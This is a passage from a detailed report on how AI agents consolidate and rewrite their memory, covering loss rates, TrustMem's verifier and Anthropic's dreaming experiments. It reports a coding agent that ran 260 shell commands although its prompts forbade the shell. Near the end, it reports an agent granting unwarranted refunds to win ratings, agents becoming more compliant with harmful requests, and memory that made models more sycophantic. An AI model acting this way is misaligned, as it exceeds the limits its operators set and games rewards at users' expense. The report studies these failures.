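Here h is the uncertainty about the answer once the question is known, in bits, B is the size of the memory in bits, and N is the number of possible answers. If a question has 1,024 equally likely answers, h is 10. With a memory of 4 bits, the model would be wrong at least half the time, because (10 − 4 − 1) / 10 = 0.5. The bound is correct, but it hardly constrains ordinary notes, because a page of text holds thousands of bits, far more than it takes to specify any single answer.

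The bigger difficulty is that the consolidator writes its notes before anyone has asked the question. Colaco and Lahjouji put the number of extra bits this requires at the number needed to identify the question, but it can be much higher. Suppose there are eight unrelated yes/no facts, and the question could be about any one of them. Notes written before the question need eight bits instead of one, which is seven extra, although identifying the question takes only three.

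One of Colaco and Lahjouji's experiments suggests that choosing what to keep matters more than having room for it. They hid a value in 2,000 to 8,000 tokens of text and deleted part of the model's cache, which holds its intermediate results for each token. Accuracy fell from 100% to almost zero once less than about a quarter of the cache remained. A quarter of even the smallest cache covers about 500 tokens, so the deletion methods had room for the value but removed it. Colaco and Lahjouji instead conclude that the budget had dropped below what the answer required.

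### Memory that can recover what it dropped

Colaco and Lahjouji call a memory reversible if the agent can get a dropped detail back when a later question needs it. A system that summarises conversations but keeps the originals searchable is reversible, while one that overwrites its notes and deletes the originals is irreversible. MemGPT is reversible as long as it keeps the raw messages and not only summaries of them.

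Even a reversible memory needs something to prompt the search. Zahn and Chana (2026), in *Facts as First-Class Objects*, had Claude compress 2,000 facts about drugs into a summary of about 3,000 characters and then asked it about 20 of them. It answered 40% correctly, said it did not have the information for the other 60%, and got none wrong. An agent that knows it is missing a fact can go and look for it. (The 40% is hard to explain, since 3,000 characters leave only one and a half for each fact, so the exact figure deserves little weight.)

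Lost instructions are harder to notice, because the model has a sensible default to use in place of each one. Zahn and Chana also placed 20 unusual project rules in an 88-turn conversation, such as a limit of seven retries where the usual number is three. They summarised the conversation, added more work, and summarised again. After three rounds, 46% of the rules remained, and the model broke the missing ones with no sign of uncertainty. An archive would contain the seven-retry limit, but the agent would have no reason to search for it.

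### Does the error accelerate?

Colaco and Lahjouji expect that with irreversible memory, the error in later answers will grow faster than linearly with the number of summaries, while with reversible memory it will stay level. They expect this growth because mistakes reinforce each other. A consolidator often searches the existing notes for material related to the new episodes, so a false note can influence what it finds. Suppose a user orders a vegan meal for a guest and the consolidator records that the user is vegan. At the next round, a search for her food preferences returns that note along with two restaurants she liked, and the consolidator writes that she prefers vegan restaurants. The following search can then return both false notes.

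For the error to accelerate like this, each rewrite has to do more damage than the last. At the constant 5% loss used earlier, each rewrite removes fewer details than the one before, because fewer remain. If the loss instead starts at 2% and rises by two percentage points each time, 73% of the details survive five rewrites, compared with 90% at a constant 2%.

Colaco and Lahjouji tested the prediction with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small open model, on a single consumer graphics card. The model read a long document, with twelve facts spread through it, in pieces. The researchers varied how often it compacted its memory. In the irreversible version, a new summary replaced the working memory. In the reversible version, the program kept every piece and retrieved the relevant one for each question. The researchers chart the result for each number of compactions, but their text gives only the range.

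The reversible memory recalled about 95% of the facts at every frequency, as predicted. The irreversible memory recalled between 33% and 56%, or roughly four to seven facts, and did worst when the model summarised most often. The gap is large, but it doesn't show that losses accelerate. Colaco and Lahjouji describe the irreversible memory as losing about half its facts at every frequency, which suggests that much of the loss came early. The test also left out the mechanism they propose. Each summary replaced a single working memory, so a false note couldn't affect what the program retrieved for the next summary.

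The two versions reportedly had the same average budget. That can only refer to the text the model read at one time, because the reversible version also kept the entire document. The test therefore supports keeping the originals when storage is cheap.

### A hundred rounds of rewriting

Repeated rewriting can lose information much as the children's game of telephone does, when players whisper a message along a line. In *LLM as a Broken Telephone*, Mohamed, Geng and colleagues (2025) had small open models translate short English texts into another language and back 100 times, using each result as the next input. The task did not involve shortening the texts, so every lost fact was a mistake.

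One text originally said that a lorry driver was fined after his load of slabs fell on a bend and wrecked a car worth £50,000. After ten rounds of translation through Thai, it said that a bus had been fined $50,000 because a rock fell off it. After 50 rounds, the bus was receiving $50,000 in compensation, and after 100, the money went to a small car. Every version is fluent and gives a precise sum, so a reader who saw only the last one would have little reason to doubt the figure.

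Most of the loss came early. In the most complicated chain, two models passed each text through French, Thai, Chinese and German. After ten rounds, the original supported only 5.4% of the claims in the text, as judged by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and after 100 rounds it supported 4%. When models rephrased English texts without translating them, the loss was steadier and had not clearly levelled off by round 100.

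In one test, where the model translated through French with nearly all randomness switched off, accuracy fell slightly in the first two rounds and then held steady, presumably because the model had reached a wording that it reproduced each time. A consolidator is less likely to settle on a fixed wording, because new episodes arrive before every rewrite. Stricter instructions to preserve every detail also reduced the loss.

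These models had seven to nine billion parameters, and far stronger ones now exist. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested 19 models, including the best available that spring, on documents from 52 professions. Each task came with an instruction that undid it. For example, a model might split an accounting ledger into one file per category and then, in a separate session, merge the files back into one. A perfect model would return the original document, so a program could compare the result with the original and score how much had survived.

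The first two columns of figures below are measured scores, in per cent. The last column shows what would remain if every later pair of edits did proportionally as much damage as the first pair.

| Model | After 2 edits | After 20 edits | After 20, at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 80.9 | 72.2 |
| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2 | 73.1 | 55.0 |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3 | 71.5 | 55.6 |
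| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 64.1 | 39.4 |
| GPT 5 | 91.5 | 48.3 | 41.1 |

All five models scored higher than a constant rate of loss would imply, so their losses slowed down. In a longer run, GPT 5.4's score kept falling, from 72.9% after 20 edits to 58.7% after 100, but the decline did not accelerate. Short tests also predicted long-run results poorly. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 scored almost the same after two edits but were 16 points apart after 20.

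A few large failures account for about 80% of the total loss. In most rounds a model returned the document nearly intact, but in a few it lost ten points or more at once. By the twentieth edit, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had at least one such failure. This pattern is closer to the collapse reported in the ACE paper than to a steady 5% loss. But a program that compares lengths would probably miss many of these failures, because the strongest models mostly altered content, whereas weaker ones deleted it.

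Tasks that reorganise a whole document, such as splitting, merging and classifying, were also harder than local changes, and much of a consolidator's work is merging and classifying. After 20 edits, GPT 5.4 scored 91.4% on documents of about 1,000 tokens and 59.9% on documents of about 10,000, so a growing memory may lose a larger share of its content at each rewrite. The error would then accelerate for a different reason from the one Colaco and Lahjouji give.

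The test measures editing of a fixed document, with no new conversations, so it can't show whether false notes lead to more false notes. That part of the prediction remains untested.

### Why some summaries lose almost nothing

Tests of summaries written during an agent's work give very different figures. *Same Context, Different Agents* (2026) examined agents that analyse data and rewrite their working memory at every step. On one set of tasks, most models kept 92% to 100% of their computed values at each rewrite. *Delivery, Not Storage* (2026) followed a coding agent with no separate memory store through 108 successive summaries, and 106 of them, including the first, contained none of the ten facts in the test. The other two came after a search by the agent happened to bring the facts back into its context, but the facts were gone again one summary later.

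The difference probably depends on whether the model could predict that it would need the information. A value it just computed is part of the current task, but a fact unrelated to the current step looks unnecessary. Most of what a background consolidator reads looks unnecessary in this way.

How much survives also depends on the kind of information. In *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment* (2026), 36.8% of the tested content survived three rounds of summarising, with a new conversation added each time. The summaries kept 62.0% of general knowledge, 36.3% of corrections to how the agent should do something, and 31.5% of facts about particular events. Training the same material into the model's weights preserved between 75% and 94% of each kind.

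Because the logs of its session had been saved, the coding agent in *Delivery, Not Storage* was eventually able to recover facts missing from its memory. It searched the logs for them and copied them into its final report. Every prompt had forbidden it to use the shell, but it ran 260 shell commands, 38 of them to look for the facts.

### How TrustMem checks each change

If rewriting can't be avoided, developers can train the consolidator to do it more carefully through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various outputs and the training makes those with higher rewards more likely. Most earlier systems based the reward on whether an agent answered questions correctly from the finished memory. Developers can't tell from such a reward which of the many updates caused a mistake, and OpenAI's tests of ChatGPT's replies have the same limitation.

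Yang, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *TRUSTMEM*, therefore reward each update separately. Their consolidator reads the input one chunk at a time. For each chunk it can write a new entry, revise an old one, remove one or do nothing, and ordinary code carries out its choice. A second language model, the verifier, then receives the chunk, the edits, and the entries that the edits touched or retrieved. It answers three questions:

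- Coverage: did the important information in the chunk reach the memory? If not, this is an omission.
- Preservation: did valid older entries survive? If not, the update has corrupted or wrongly deleted them.
- Faithfulness: does the chunk or the earlier memory support everything new? If not, the update contains an invention, which Yang and colleagues call a hallucination.

The verifier combines its answers into a score between 0 and 1. Other trained consolidators made all three kinds of error in the paper's examples. According to one text, nothing remained of the mosaics in a church, and an abbot had later left a description. A system called MEM1 stored that the abbot had described the mosaics as lively and covering the walls. Another, MemAgent, read a list of sample commands for a classification exercise and recorded them as things the user had done.

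### From a judgement to a reward

The verifier's score is one of five terms in the reward for an update:

R = R_task + R_act + 0.1 R_ver + 0.05 R_eff + 0.1 R_type

R_task measures how well a model answers questions from the finished memory. R_act checks that the edits are in a format the program can carry out, R_ver is the verifier's score, R_eff rewards a compact memory, and R_type rewards specific content. For each training example, the consolidator produces eight runs. Training compares each run's reward with the average of the eight and makes the better runs more likely.

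The verifier's score has a weight of only 0.1. In an invented example, update A comes from a run with a task score of 0.70 and has a verifier score of 0.4, while update B comes from a run with a task score of 0.60 and has a verifier score of 0.9. If the other terms are equal, A contributes 0.70 + 0.04 = 0.74 and B contributes 0.60 + 0.09 = 0.69. The training would favour A, although the verifier rated it much less reliable.

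Yang and colleagues add a second step that corrects for this. Among the alternatives for a chunk, the program picks the updates with the highest and lowest verifier scores. If the scores differ by more than 0.15, training raises the probability of the higher-scoring update relative to the other. If A and B were the two extremes, this step would favour B. Training on the pair uses only the order of the scores, so it still works if the verifier is too strict or too lenient overall.

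They trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 562 examples, which took about two days on 32 of Nvidia's H100 processors.

### What the training improved

Yang and colleagues measured reliability by having GPT-4o-mini check each system's updates on 463 held-out examples. The table gives the share of updates with a major error. The last column is calculated from the reductions they report against the best competing system for each type of error.

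| Error | TrustMem | Best competitor (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Omission | 8.08% | about 13.5% |
| Corruption | 0.14% | about 0.67% |
| Invention | 0.01% | about 0.02% |

Inventions halved, but the difference is about one update in 10,000, so it probably comes from very few cases. The reduction in omissions is more substantial.

These rates look much better than TrustMem's results on *HaluMem*, the benchmark that compares a memory with a prepared list of what it should contain. There TrustMem recorded 56.7% of the expected memories, and 67.8% of what it extracted was accurate. It made 46.8% of the required updates correctly and missed 48.6%. That is still clearly better than the 2025 version of Mem0, which made 25.5% correctly. The 8% omission rate is the share of updates in which the judge noticed a serious gap, regardless of how much each one left out, so it evidently doesn't mean that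 92% of the information is kept.

*HaluMem* also shows why a consolidator needs a reward for coverage as well as accuracy. A memory that is almost empty contains very few false statements. AtomMem, another trained system, had the most accurate entries, at 87.5%, but recorded only 0.28% of what it should have.

Task scores also improved. TrustMem averaged 65.7 on MemoryAgentBench, a set of tests that includes answering questions from long documents and learning categories from examples, compared with 59.2 for the next best system, Mem-α, which uses the same base model. The most relevant exception was LongMemEval, which tests memory of long chat histories and is the task closest to an assistant's everyday work. TrustMem's trained consolidator scored 55.0 there, slightly below the 58.1 scored by a simple keyword search that gave a model the two most relevant pieces of the original text.

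Yang and colleagues also trained versions with one part missing or changed and compared their average task scores.

| Version | Average score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 66.3 |
| Without the reward for compactness | 61.8 |
| Verifier's score used only as a reward, without ranking | 60.3 |
| Without the verifier's reward | 58.7 |
| Without the reward for edits the program can carry out | 54.0 |

The ranking step added six points, and without it training became unstable and rewards dropped sharply. The reward for well-formed edits had the largest effect. The comparison doesn't include error rates, so it doesn't show how much the verifier contributed to the reduction in omissions and corruptions.

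### One language model judging another

TrustMem was trained to pass a language model's checks for missing, damaged and unsupported content, and a language model with much the same instructions then graded it. The competing systems had no such training, so some of TrustMem's advantage may come from learning what such judges accept, including errors they tend to miss.

It is unknown how much these judges overlook in memory updates, but a test by Laban and colleagues gives reason for concern. They checked whether GPT 5.4, a much stronger model than GPT-4o-mini, could replace their programs for comparing documents. Its scores explained at most 25% of the variation in the programs' scores. Model judges like these are poor at weighing serious errors that barely alter the text, such as a changed quantity in a recipe.

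The TrustMem paper itself contains a small example. A source text places an air force base called RAAF Base Edinburgh 25 km north of Adelaide. TrustMem's note, which the researchers present as faithful, adds that the base is near Edinburgh, South Australia. The addition is harmless because the place exists, but it isn't in the source text. The characters in Generative Agents embellished in the same way.

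The verifier also reads only part of the memory, so an update can pass all three checks even if it contradicts an entry that was neither changed nor retrieved.

### After hundreds of changes

Suppose TrustMem's error rates stay the same however long it runs. If one type of error occurs in a share p of updates, then on average n × p out of n updates contain it. If the errors are also independent across updates, the chance of at least one in n updates is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

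| Error | Chance after 10 updates | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omission (8.08%) | 57% | over 99% | over 99% |
| Corruption (0.14%) | 1.4% | 13% | 50% |
| Invention (0.01%) | 0.1% | 1% | 5% |

After 500 updates, the memory would have suffered about 40 major omissions. These figures count faulty updates but don't measure how much information each one destroyed. They may also be too optimistic for a memory that keeps growing, because GPT 5.4 did badly on longer documents.

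Errors that the judge considers minor don't count, and neither do false statements already in the memory. The instructions treat earlier notes as valid support, so once an invented claim is in the memory, every later update that repeats it passes as faithful. The Lisbon note would probably have passed these checks too, since the instructions allow a concise summary to leave out inessential details.

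The limitation can be put as a formula. Let d be the share of the original details on which two versions of a memory differ, and suppose the verifier guarantees that no update changes more than ε. Then:

d(M(0), M(n)) ≤ d(M(0), M(1)) + … + d(M(n−1), M(n)) ≤ n × ε

If ε is 1%, the guaranteed limit on changed details reaches 100% after 100 updates, so it no longer rules anything out. The actual drift may be much smaller, but checking each update separately can't show that.

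Comparing the notes with the original episodes gives a limit on total loss that doesn't grow with the number of rewrites. If today's notes differ from those episodes by at most 1%, that limit holds whether the notes have been rewritten ten times or a thousand. The verifier would have to reread at least a sample of the old episodes, which takes more compute than reading the latest chunk.

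## Claude's dreams and Anthropic's tests of them

Anthropic's version of dreaming writes a second memory store and leaves the original unchanged, so a developer can compare the two and discard the new one. The consolidator also receives word-for-word records of past sessions, so it can check a note against what happened. In November 2026, Anthropic published experiments on agent memory, including a single run in which such a check caught a false note that had made an agent repeat itself without making progress. The longest experiment, a wiki built over 128 sessions, measured the memory's overall gain, which can hide losses during the experiment.

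### What a dream reads and writes

Anthropic announced dreaming on 6 May 2026 as part of Claude Managed Agents, a service on which developers run agents built on Claude. SiliconANGLE (2026) contrasted dreaming with compaction, which is limited to one conversation with one agent. A dream can draw on the sessions of many agents, so it may detect a mistake that each of them made only once.

The agents already write notes during their own sessions. According to Anthropic's *Dreams*, the documentation for the feature, these notes are "local and incremental", and over many sessions the store fills with duplicates, contradictions and stale entries. A dream is a separate job that cleans this up. The developer chooses a memory store, between 1 and 100 past sessions and a model to do the work, and can add instructions of up to 4,096 characters. In the notation used earlier:

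M′ = C(M, {E(1), …, E(k)}, I), with 1 ≤ k ≤ 100

M is the existing store, the E terms are the chosen sessions, I is the instructions, and M′ is the new store. The consolidator leaves M unchanged and writes M′, in which it merges duplicates, replaces stale or contradicted entries with the latest value, and adds its own insights.

Preferring the latest value works well for an address, but less well when the latest value is a mistake. If a supplier has always given customers 30 days to pay and a colleague typed "3 days" in yesterday's session, the rule selects the typo.

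The instructions can tell the dream what to focus on, such as coding style, and what to ignore, such as one-off debugging notes. They can also name content to keep unchanged, which is useful for standing rules. But the dream will generally not make a requested change to one particular sentence, and Anthropic recommends making such edits directly in the new store.

A dream takes between a few minutes and a few tens of minutes. The developer can watch what the consolidator reads and writes, and can review the record afterwards. OpenAI describes nothing comparable for ChatGPT. If a dream fails or someone cancels it, the unfinished store also remains, which helps with finding the fault. However, a program that always attached the newest store without checking whether the dream had finished could give an agent an incomplete memory.

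When the dream is done, the developer can discard the new store or attach it to future sessions, either in place of the old one or alongside it. Anthropic's launch post, *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), says developers can either review the changes first or let dreaming update the memory automatically. Automatic updates are convenient, but they give up most of the protection of a separate store because nobody compares the new store with the old one.

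Anthropic charges the chosen model's usual token price for dreams, and the cost grows roughly in proportion to the number and length of the sessions. If an agent runs 20 sessions a day and dreams every night, the consolidator reads each transcript once when each dream covers only that day's sessions. When each dream covers the latest 100 sessions, the consolidator reads each transcript five times. This costs about five times as much, but the consolidator can check each new note against its source on four more nights.

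At launch, dreaming worked with Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, according to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*. By June 2026, the documentation also listed Opus 4.8, but dreaming was still a research preview and developers had to request access.

### Harvey's sixfold gain

The launch post's only performance figure for dreaming comes from a customer, Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers. Harvey uses Managed Agents for long legal drafts and other documents. Anthropic reports that completion rates in Harvey's own tests rose about sixfold with dreaming.

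A completion rate can't exceed 100%, so a sixfold rise means Harvey's agents had been finishing at most about one task in six. An agent that already finishes half its tasks can at best double its rate. The lessons Harvey's agents remembered included workarounds for certain file types and patterns specific to certain tools. One note on how to open an awkward file type could let the agents finish every task that involves it, so a gain this large is believable when a few recurring obstacles block most of the work.

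The post doesn't include the number of tasks or what Harvey compared. If the earlier agents had no memory at all, some of the gain would come from the notes the later agents wrote during their sessions, not from the dreams.

### Claude Code's background process

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, apparently also consolidates memory in the background. Anthropic's documentation for dreams covers Managed Agents, while the evidence for Claude Code, like the name "autoDream" for its process, comes from outsiders who studied leaked source code. *Agent Memory Systems*, a personal wiki, uses the leak to list seven layers of memory. One layer holds append-only session logs kept by a background program called KAIROS, and another holds facts that autoDream has consolidated.

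If that is right, Claude Code keeps its episodes apart from its notes. But the leaked code is from a single date and may include features that were never switched on. It also doesn't show how accurate the resulting notes are.

### Four layers of memory

Anthropic's engineering team explained the company's thinking more fully in November in *The components of agent memory* (2026). It starts from the difficulty that Claude has to decide what is worth remembering before it knows what comes next. Park Jeong-hwan's Korean summary, *에이전트 메모리, 많이 저장하기보다 검증하고 다시 정리하기* (2026), sets out the four layers that Anthropic distinguishes.

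| Layer | What it holds | How a later session uses it |
|---|---|---|
| Transcripts | The raw record of requests, actions and observations | Searches or rereads it to find out what happened |
| Memory notes | Observations, rules and plans the agent thought important | Opens the relevant files |
| Memory representations | Notes reorganised into another form, such as a wiki with linked pages | Follows the links between subjects |
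| Injected context | A short text loaded at the start of every session | Has it in the context window already |

A higher layer can hold a short description and a pointer to the details, so the layers don't need to repeat each other. Dreaming works across the layers, correcting errors, removing duplicates, linking pages and picking what belongs in the injected context. The transcripts stay in the bottom layer, so the memory is reversible in Colaco and Lahjouji's sense, at least for as long as the developer keeps them.

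### Database questions, with and without notes

One of the study's experiments used CL-Bench, a benchmark for learning from experience. An agent answers a series of questions by querying a database. After each answer it receives the correct solution and can write notes. Every question starts a new session, so the only thing the agent carries over is the folder of files it has written. Park Jeong-hwan gives the average reward for three models:

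| Model | With memory | Without memory | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | about 0.82 | 0.564 | about 0.26 |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.833 | 0.644 | 0.189 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.838 | 0.655 | 0.183 |

The models were up to 0.09 apart without memory but finished within about 0.02 of each other with it. Opus 5 with notes did much better than its successor without them.

The conditions were favourable because the agent received the right answer every time. ACE's playbook also improved an agent's labelling of financial reports when the agent had the answers, but made the labelling worse when it didn't. Without the answers, an agent might write very different notes about the same database. The experiment supports note-taking in general more than dreaming, because the agent wrote its notes as it worked.

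According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic álmodni tanítja az AI-modelljeit, hogy kijavítsák a saját emlékeiket* (2026), a Hungarian report on the study, the more advanced Claude models did better when the researchers told them only that they could take notes for later tasks and let them decide what to write.

Continual-ARC, a benchmark published at about the same time, produced nearly the opposite result. It gives an agent small grid puzzles that return later with new inputs, and penalizes it for every wrong answer and every demonstration it requests. *Told what to keep, they keep it* (2026), a blog post about the results, describes three agents running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna. The agents' penalties hardly fell on returning puzzles if they chose for themselves what to keep. When the researchers told them to keep one working program per puzzle, their penalties fell by 17% to 62% of the reduction that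 perfect learning could have achieved.

In one of the three programs, the notes reached the model on almost every return, but they contained general advice that did not change the cost. On the 46 returns where a note named the puzzle in question, the agent solved 52%, compared with 81% on the other 129. The agent may have written such notes mostly about puzzles it found difficult, so the lower rate doesn't necessarily mean that the notes did harm.

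The two results are compatible if an instruction's usefulness depends on how well it fits the task. "Keep one working program" suits puzzles that return, and the researchers knew that these would. The models also differed, and some may be better at choosing what to write down. Neither result supports a general rule that a model should, or shouldn't, be told what to remember.

### The same game with 413 files and with ten

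Anthropic also had two models play *Pokémon Red*, a video game in which the player explores a world and collects badges by beating gym leaders. Each model had a folder it could read and write to. The figures below, from РБК-Україна's *Claude навчився "спати", як людина*, describe the folders after about 10,000 steps.

| | Sonnet 3.7 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Files | 413 | 10 |
| Folders | 225 | 3 |
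| Characters of notes | about 978,000 | about 43,400 |
| Badges | 1 | 4 |

Sonnet 3.7 wrote down nearly everything and often opened a new file for a single battle, object or character. The game state kept changing, so the notes soon went out of date, and the model spent more and more of its time tidying them. Qubit reports that the model once created and deleted files for 17 steps in a row without making a move.

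Fable 5 mostly wrote down what it could not look up on the screen. It could check its money or position at any time, but it would lose a strategy it had tried or a rule it had worked out unless it made a note. Its notes were also short enough to reread, at about 11,000 tokens compared with about 245,000 for Sonnet 3.7, assuming roughly four characters per token.

The comparison can't show that fewer notes make a better player, because more than a year separates the two models and Fable 5 would very probably have collected more badges even without notes. Thomas, in *Claude tournait en rond dans Pokémon*, also points out that each model played only one game, and that the company that makes the models described both games. Separating the effect of the notes from that of the model would require giving Fable 5 the folder that Sonnet 3.7 wrote, or the reverse, and playing several games with each.

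The runs do illustrate a drawback of keeping notes that an error count would miss. Many of Sonnet 3.7's notes were presumably correct when it wrote them, but keeping them correct took steps it could have used to play the game.

### The wrong note at Mt. Moon

The case most directly relevant to dreaming comes from a later stage of the game, where the player has to cross a cave system called Mt. Moon from the entrance in the west to the exit in the east. Near the entrance is a one-way ledge. A player who steps off it drops back to the road that led to the cave and can't climb back up it.

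Beside the entrance stands a Pokémon Center, a building where the player's creatures recover. Claude used it as a landmark, but wrote in its notes that it stood on the eastern side of the mountain. The error then caused the trouble in a few steps, as Qubit describes them:

1. The agent left the Pokémon Center. According to its notes it was now east of the mountain, so it believed it had already crossed the cave.
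2. It set off on that assumption and fell from the ledge, back to the road it had come by.
3. The note was still in the folder, and the agent made the same mistake again.
4. After the third fall from the same ledge, it walked back to the previous town. It never reached Cerulean City, on the far side of the cave.

The researchers then ran a dream on the same folder. The model compared its notes with the word-for-word log of the session, found that they gave the wrong position for the building, and corrected the entry. With the corrected note, the agent went straight back to the cave and reached Cerulean City after just under 2,000 steps.

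The agent was caught in the loop described at the start of this report. It acted on the note without checking it, even though the evidence against the note was in the session log all along. TrustMem's verifier might not have helped either, since it accepts earlier notes as support. The dream provided a way out by treating the note as a claim that needed evidence.

As proof that dreaming works, one failed run and one successful run are weak. Suppose the correction made no difference and every run had the same chance p of getting through. The chance that the uncorrected run fails and the corrected one succeeds is then:

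p × (1 − p)

This probability is highest, at 25%, when p is one half, so luck alone could produce the published pattern up to a quarter of the time. If five pairs of runs had all shown that pattern, the probability would be at most 0.25^5, or about 0.1%.

A reader can follow each step from the wrong note to the ledge, so the evidence that this note caused these falls is quite convincing and doesn't rest on the two outcomes alone. This one example doesn't show how often a dream finds such an error, or how often it "corrects" a note that was right. Measuring either rate would require a store with a known number of planted mistakes among true notes.

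The error was also easy to settle, because the note was false from the moment the agent wrote it and the log records the building's position. Many errors in the earlier sections are harder to settle. If a note says that a user dislikes long summaries, no single line of a transcript can prove or disprove it, and the consolidator has to judge how broadly the user meant a remark made on one occasion.

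### A wiki from 350,000 documents

In another experiment, Claude organised documents instead of its own experiences. Anthropic had bought the software company Stainless in May, and the researchers gave the agents about 350,000 of its internal documents, totalling some 420 million tokens. Agents running on Opus 5 wrote, corrected and extended a wiki over 128 successive sessions. The researchers tested it with 25 questions and counted how many of the grading criteria each answer met. The scores below come from Qubit, except for the 13% after two sessions, which comes from IT之家's *Anthropic 研究称 Claude AI 智能体可以靠“做梦”变得更聪明*.

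| What Claude could use | Criteria met |
|---|---|
| The wiki after 2 sessions | 13% |
| The wiki after 128 sessions | 48% |
| Search over the documents | 53% |
| The wiki and search | 61% |

IT之家 gives 54% for search alone, possibly because of rounding. Either way, after 128 sessions of work, the wiki alone did slightly worse than a search of the originals. A simple keyword search also beat TrustMem's trained consolidator on long chat histories. Adding the wiki to search raised the score by seven or eight points. With only 25 questions, that equals about two fully answered questions, so the gain could easily be smaller or larger on a different set.

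The combination also used about 20,000 fewer tokens per question, but building the wiki used tokens too. If the agents read every document once, they read 420 million tokens, and it would take 21,000 questions to save that many. If they read only a tenth, it would take 2,100. A company whose staff query the documents all day would reach those numbers, but one with a few questions a week would have to justify the wiki by its better answers. Letta's sleep-time compute was likewise worthwhile only when several questions shared one context.

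A second test suggests that a wiki is worth building for questions whose answers must be pieced together from several sources. Claude answered questions of this kind about documents from company mergers. Portfolio's *Az emberihez hasonló „álmodással” kísérletezik az Anthropic az AI-ügynökeinél* (2026) reports 87% accuracy with the wiki and 73% with direct search. On another task, where one document usually contained the answer, Park Jeong-hwan found no clear benefit from the wiki in Anthropic's results, as one would expect, since search finds a single document well but leaves the connections between documents to be worked out when someone asks.

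The wiki's rise from 13% to 48% over repeated updates does not necessarily contradict the finding of Dylan Zhang and colleagues that continued updating can leave an agent worse off than having no notes. Notes that already contain useful lessons have something to lose, while the wiki started almost empty and had a vast collection still to cover. It could therefore grow overall despite considerable losses. Suppose each session adds 1/128 of everything the wiki could hold and loses 1% of what is already there. The total rises in every session and reaches about 57% after 128 sessions, although more than 40% of what the sessions wrote has disappeared.

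This is only an illustration, and the real wiki may have lost very little. To find out, the researchers could take questions that the wiki answered correctly after 16 sessions and ask them again after 128. The documents also remained available throughout, so an agent that doubted a page could reread its source.

### Errors at the top

The harm an error does depends partly on where it is stored. A false sentence in a file that the agent opens in one session out of 50 affects 2% of sessions, but the same sentence in the preloaded notes, which are injected into the context of every session, affects all of them. According to Qubit, one of the study's own warnings is that a mistake in the preloaded notes carries over into every later task. Mistakes therefore do the most harm in the notes that the dreaming model judges most important, since those are the ones preloaded.

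Leaving a note out of the injected context is also risky, because the agent may never read it. Lorica (2026), in *8 Ways to Make Agent Memory Earn Its Keep*, describes an agent program in the Continual-ARC tests that stored a rule for every recurring puzzle. The program picked six memory entries before seeing the task, and on the 154 occasions when memory held the right rule, it picked that rule only 40 times (26%).

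Since rereading everything is impractical, the researchers suggest more frequent checks of notes that go out of date easily and notes the model uses a lot. Preloaded notes are, by definition, used a lot. There are also few of them, because the context window is limited, so a developer could have a person read each change to them and leave the rest to automatic updates. That seems better than applying one setting to the whole store.

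### From one dream to the next

If a developer runs a dream every week and always accepts the result, each new store becomes the next dream's input, and errors can build up from one dream to the next. Anthropic apparently doesn't consider this problem solved, since IT之家 lists the accumulation of errors among the challenges the study leaves open. The two safeguards address different parts of the problem.

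Keeping the old store makes a bad rewrite reversible. If a dream wiped out most of a store, as happened to Dynamic Cheatsheet, the developer could discard the result and lose only the fee. Gradual drift is harder to notice, because each store may differ very little from the one before, as with the Lisbon note. But the older stores remain until somebody deletes them, so the developer can also compare this month's store with the one from a year ago, which would immediately show the lost condition.

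Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* also describes a log that shows which agent and session a memory came from. A person can use it to trace a note the agent wrote itself directly to the original conversation. If a dream merged the note from five others, though, the log presumably leads to the dream, and the person would have to work back from there.

Access to the transcripts addresses drift more directly, since the consolidator can restore a detail that an earlier dream dropped. But a dream can include at most 100 sessions, which is a tenth of the history of an agent with 1,000. If the agent's notes come evenly from its whole history and the developer always selects the latest 100 sessions, the consolidator has no transcript for nine notes in ten and must either keep them unchecked or drop them.

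Transcripts also aren't independent of the notes. Once the Lisbon note has lost its condition, recent sessions contain only summaries without tables, and the message that contradicts the note is in an older session. At Mt. Moon, the game provided an outside check because the building's location didn't depend on the agent's beliefs, but a user who says nothing doesn't provide one.

The documentation offers a way to avoid the chain. A developer who has transcripts but no notes can create an empty store and run a dream on it. Nothing prevents a developer with a full store from doing the same. The dream then works from the original transcripts alone, a method that worked better than batch-by-batch updating in experiments by Dylan Zhang and colleagues. One dream can cover up to 100 sessions.

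Beyond that number, the dreams have to build on each other, but there can be far fewer of them. With 400 sessions and the 5% loss per rewrite assumed earlier, four dreams of 100 sessions each would preserve about 88% of all details on average, while an update after every session would preserve about 5%. The 88% figure is too high, because a consolidator that condenses 100 sessions at once will probably lose more than 5% of what is in them. But it would have to lose far more than that to preserve as little as updating after every session does.

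Unlike ChatGPT's users, developers can test this themselves, because they decide when a dream runs and can attach any store to any session. With 100 past sessions, they could build three stores: one from a single dream over everything, one from 20 dreams that each add five new sessions, and one from 20 dreams that each reread all the sessions so far. Agents with each store, and one with no memory, would then attempt the same new tasks. If agents did worse with the second store than with the third, that would show that rereading the earlier transcripts helps. The consolidator would read 100 sessions for each of the first two stores and 1,050, counting repeats, for the third.

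## Stored notes that make an agent less safe or more agreeable

A memory can make an agent behave worse even if everything in it is true. In several experiments, agents that had learned only from ordinary tasks became more willing to carry out harmful requests. In another, a customer service agent learned that refunds earn high ratings and began granting refunds for no good reason. Profiles written from users' past chats also made several models more likely to tell users they had done nothing wrong. A dream checks such notes against the original sessions, but this may not expose the problem because the sessions can support the notes.

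### Copying past cases

Agents tend to repeat what they did in a similar case, whether or not it was right. In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) call this experience-following and study it in three agents, mostly running on GPT-4o-mini. One writes code to answer clinicians' questions about health records, one plans a car's path for the next three seconds, and one identifies attacks in network traffic. Before each task, the program retrieved one to four similar past cases as examples. Afterwards, it could save the new request and the agent's output as another case.

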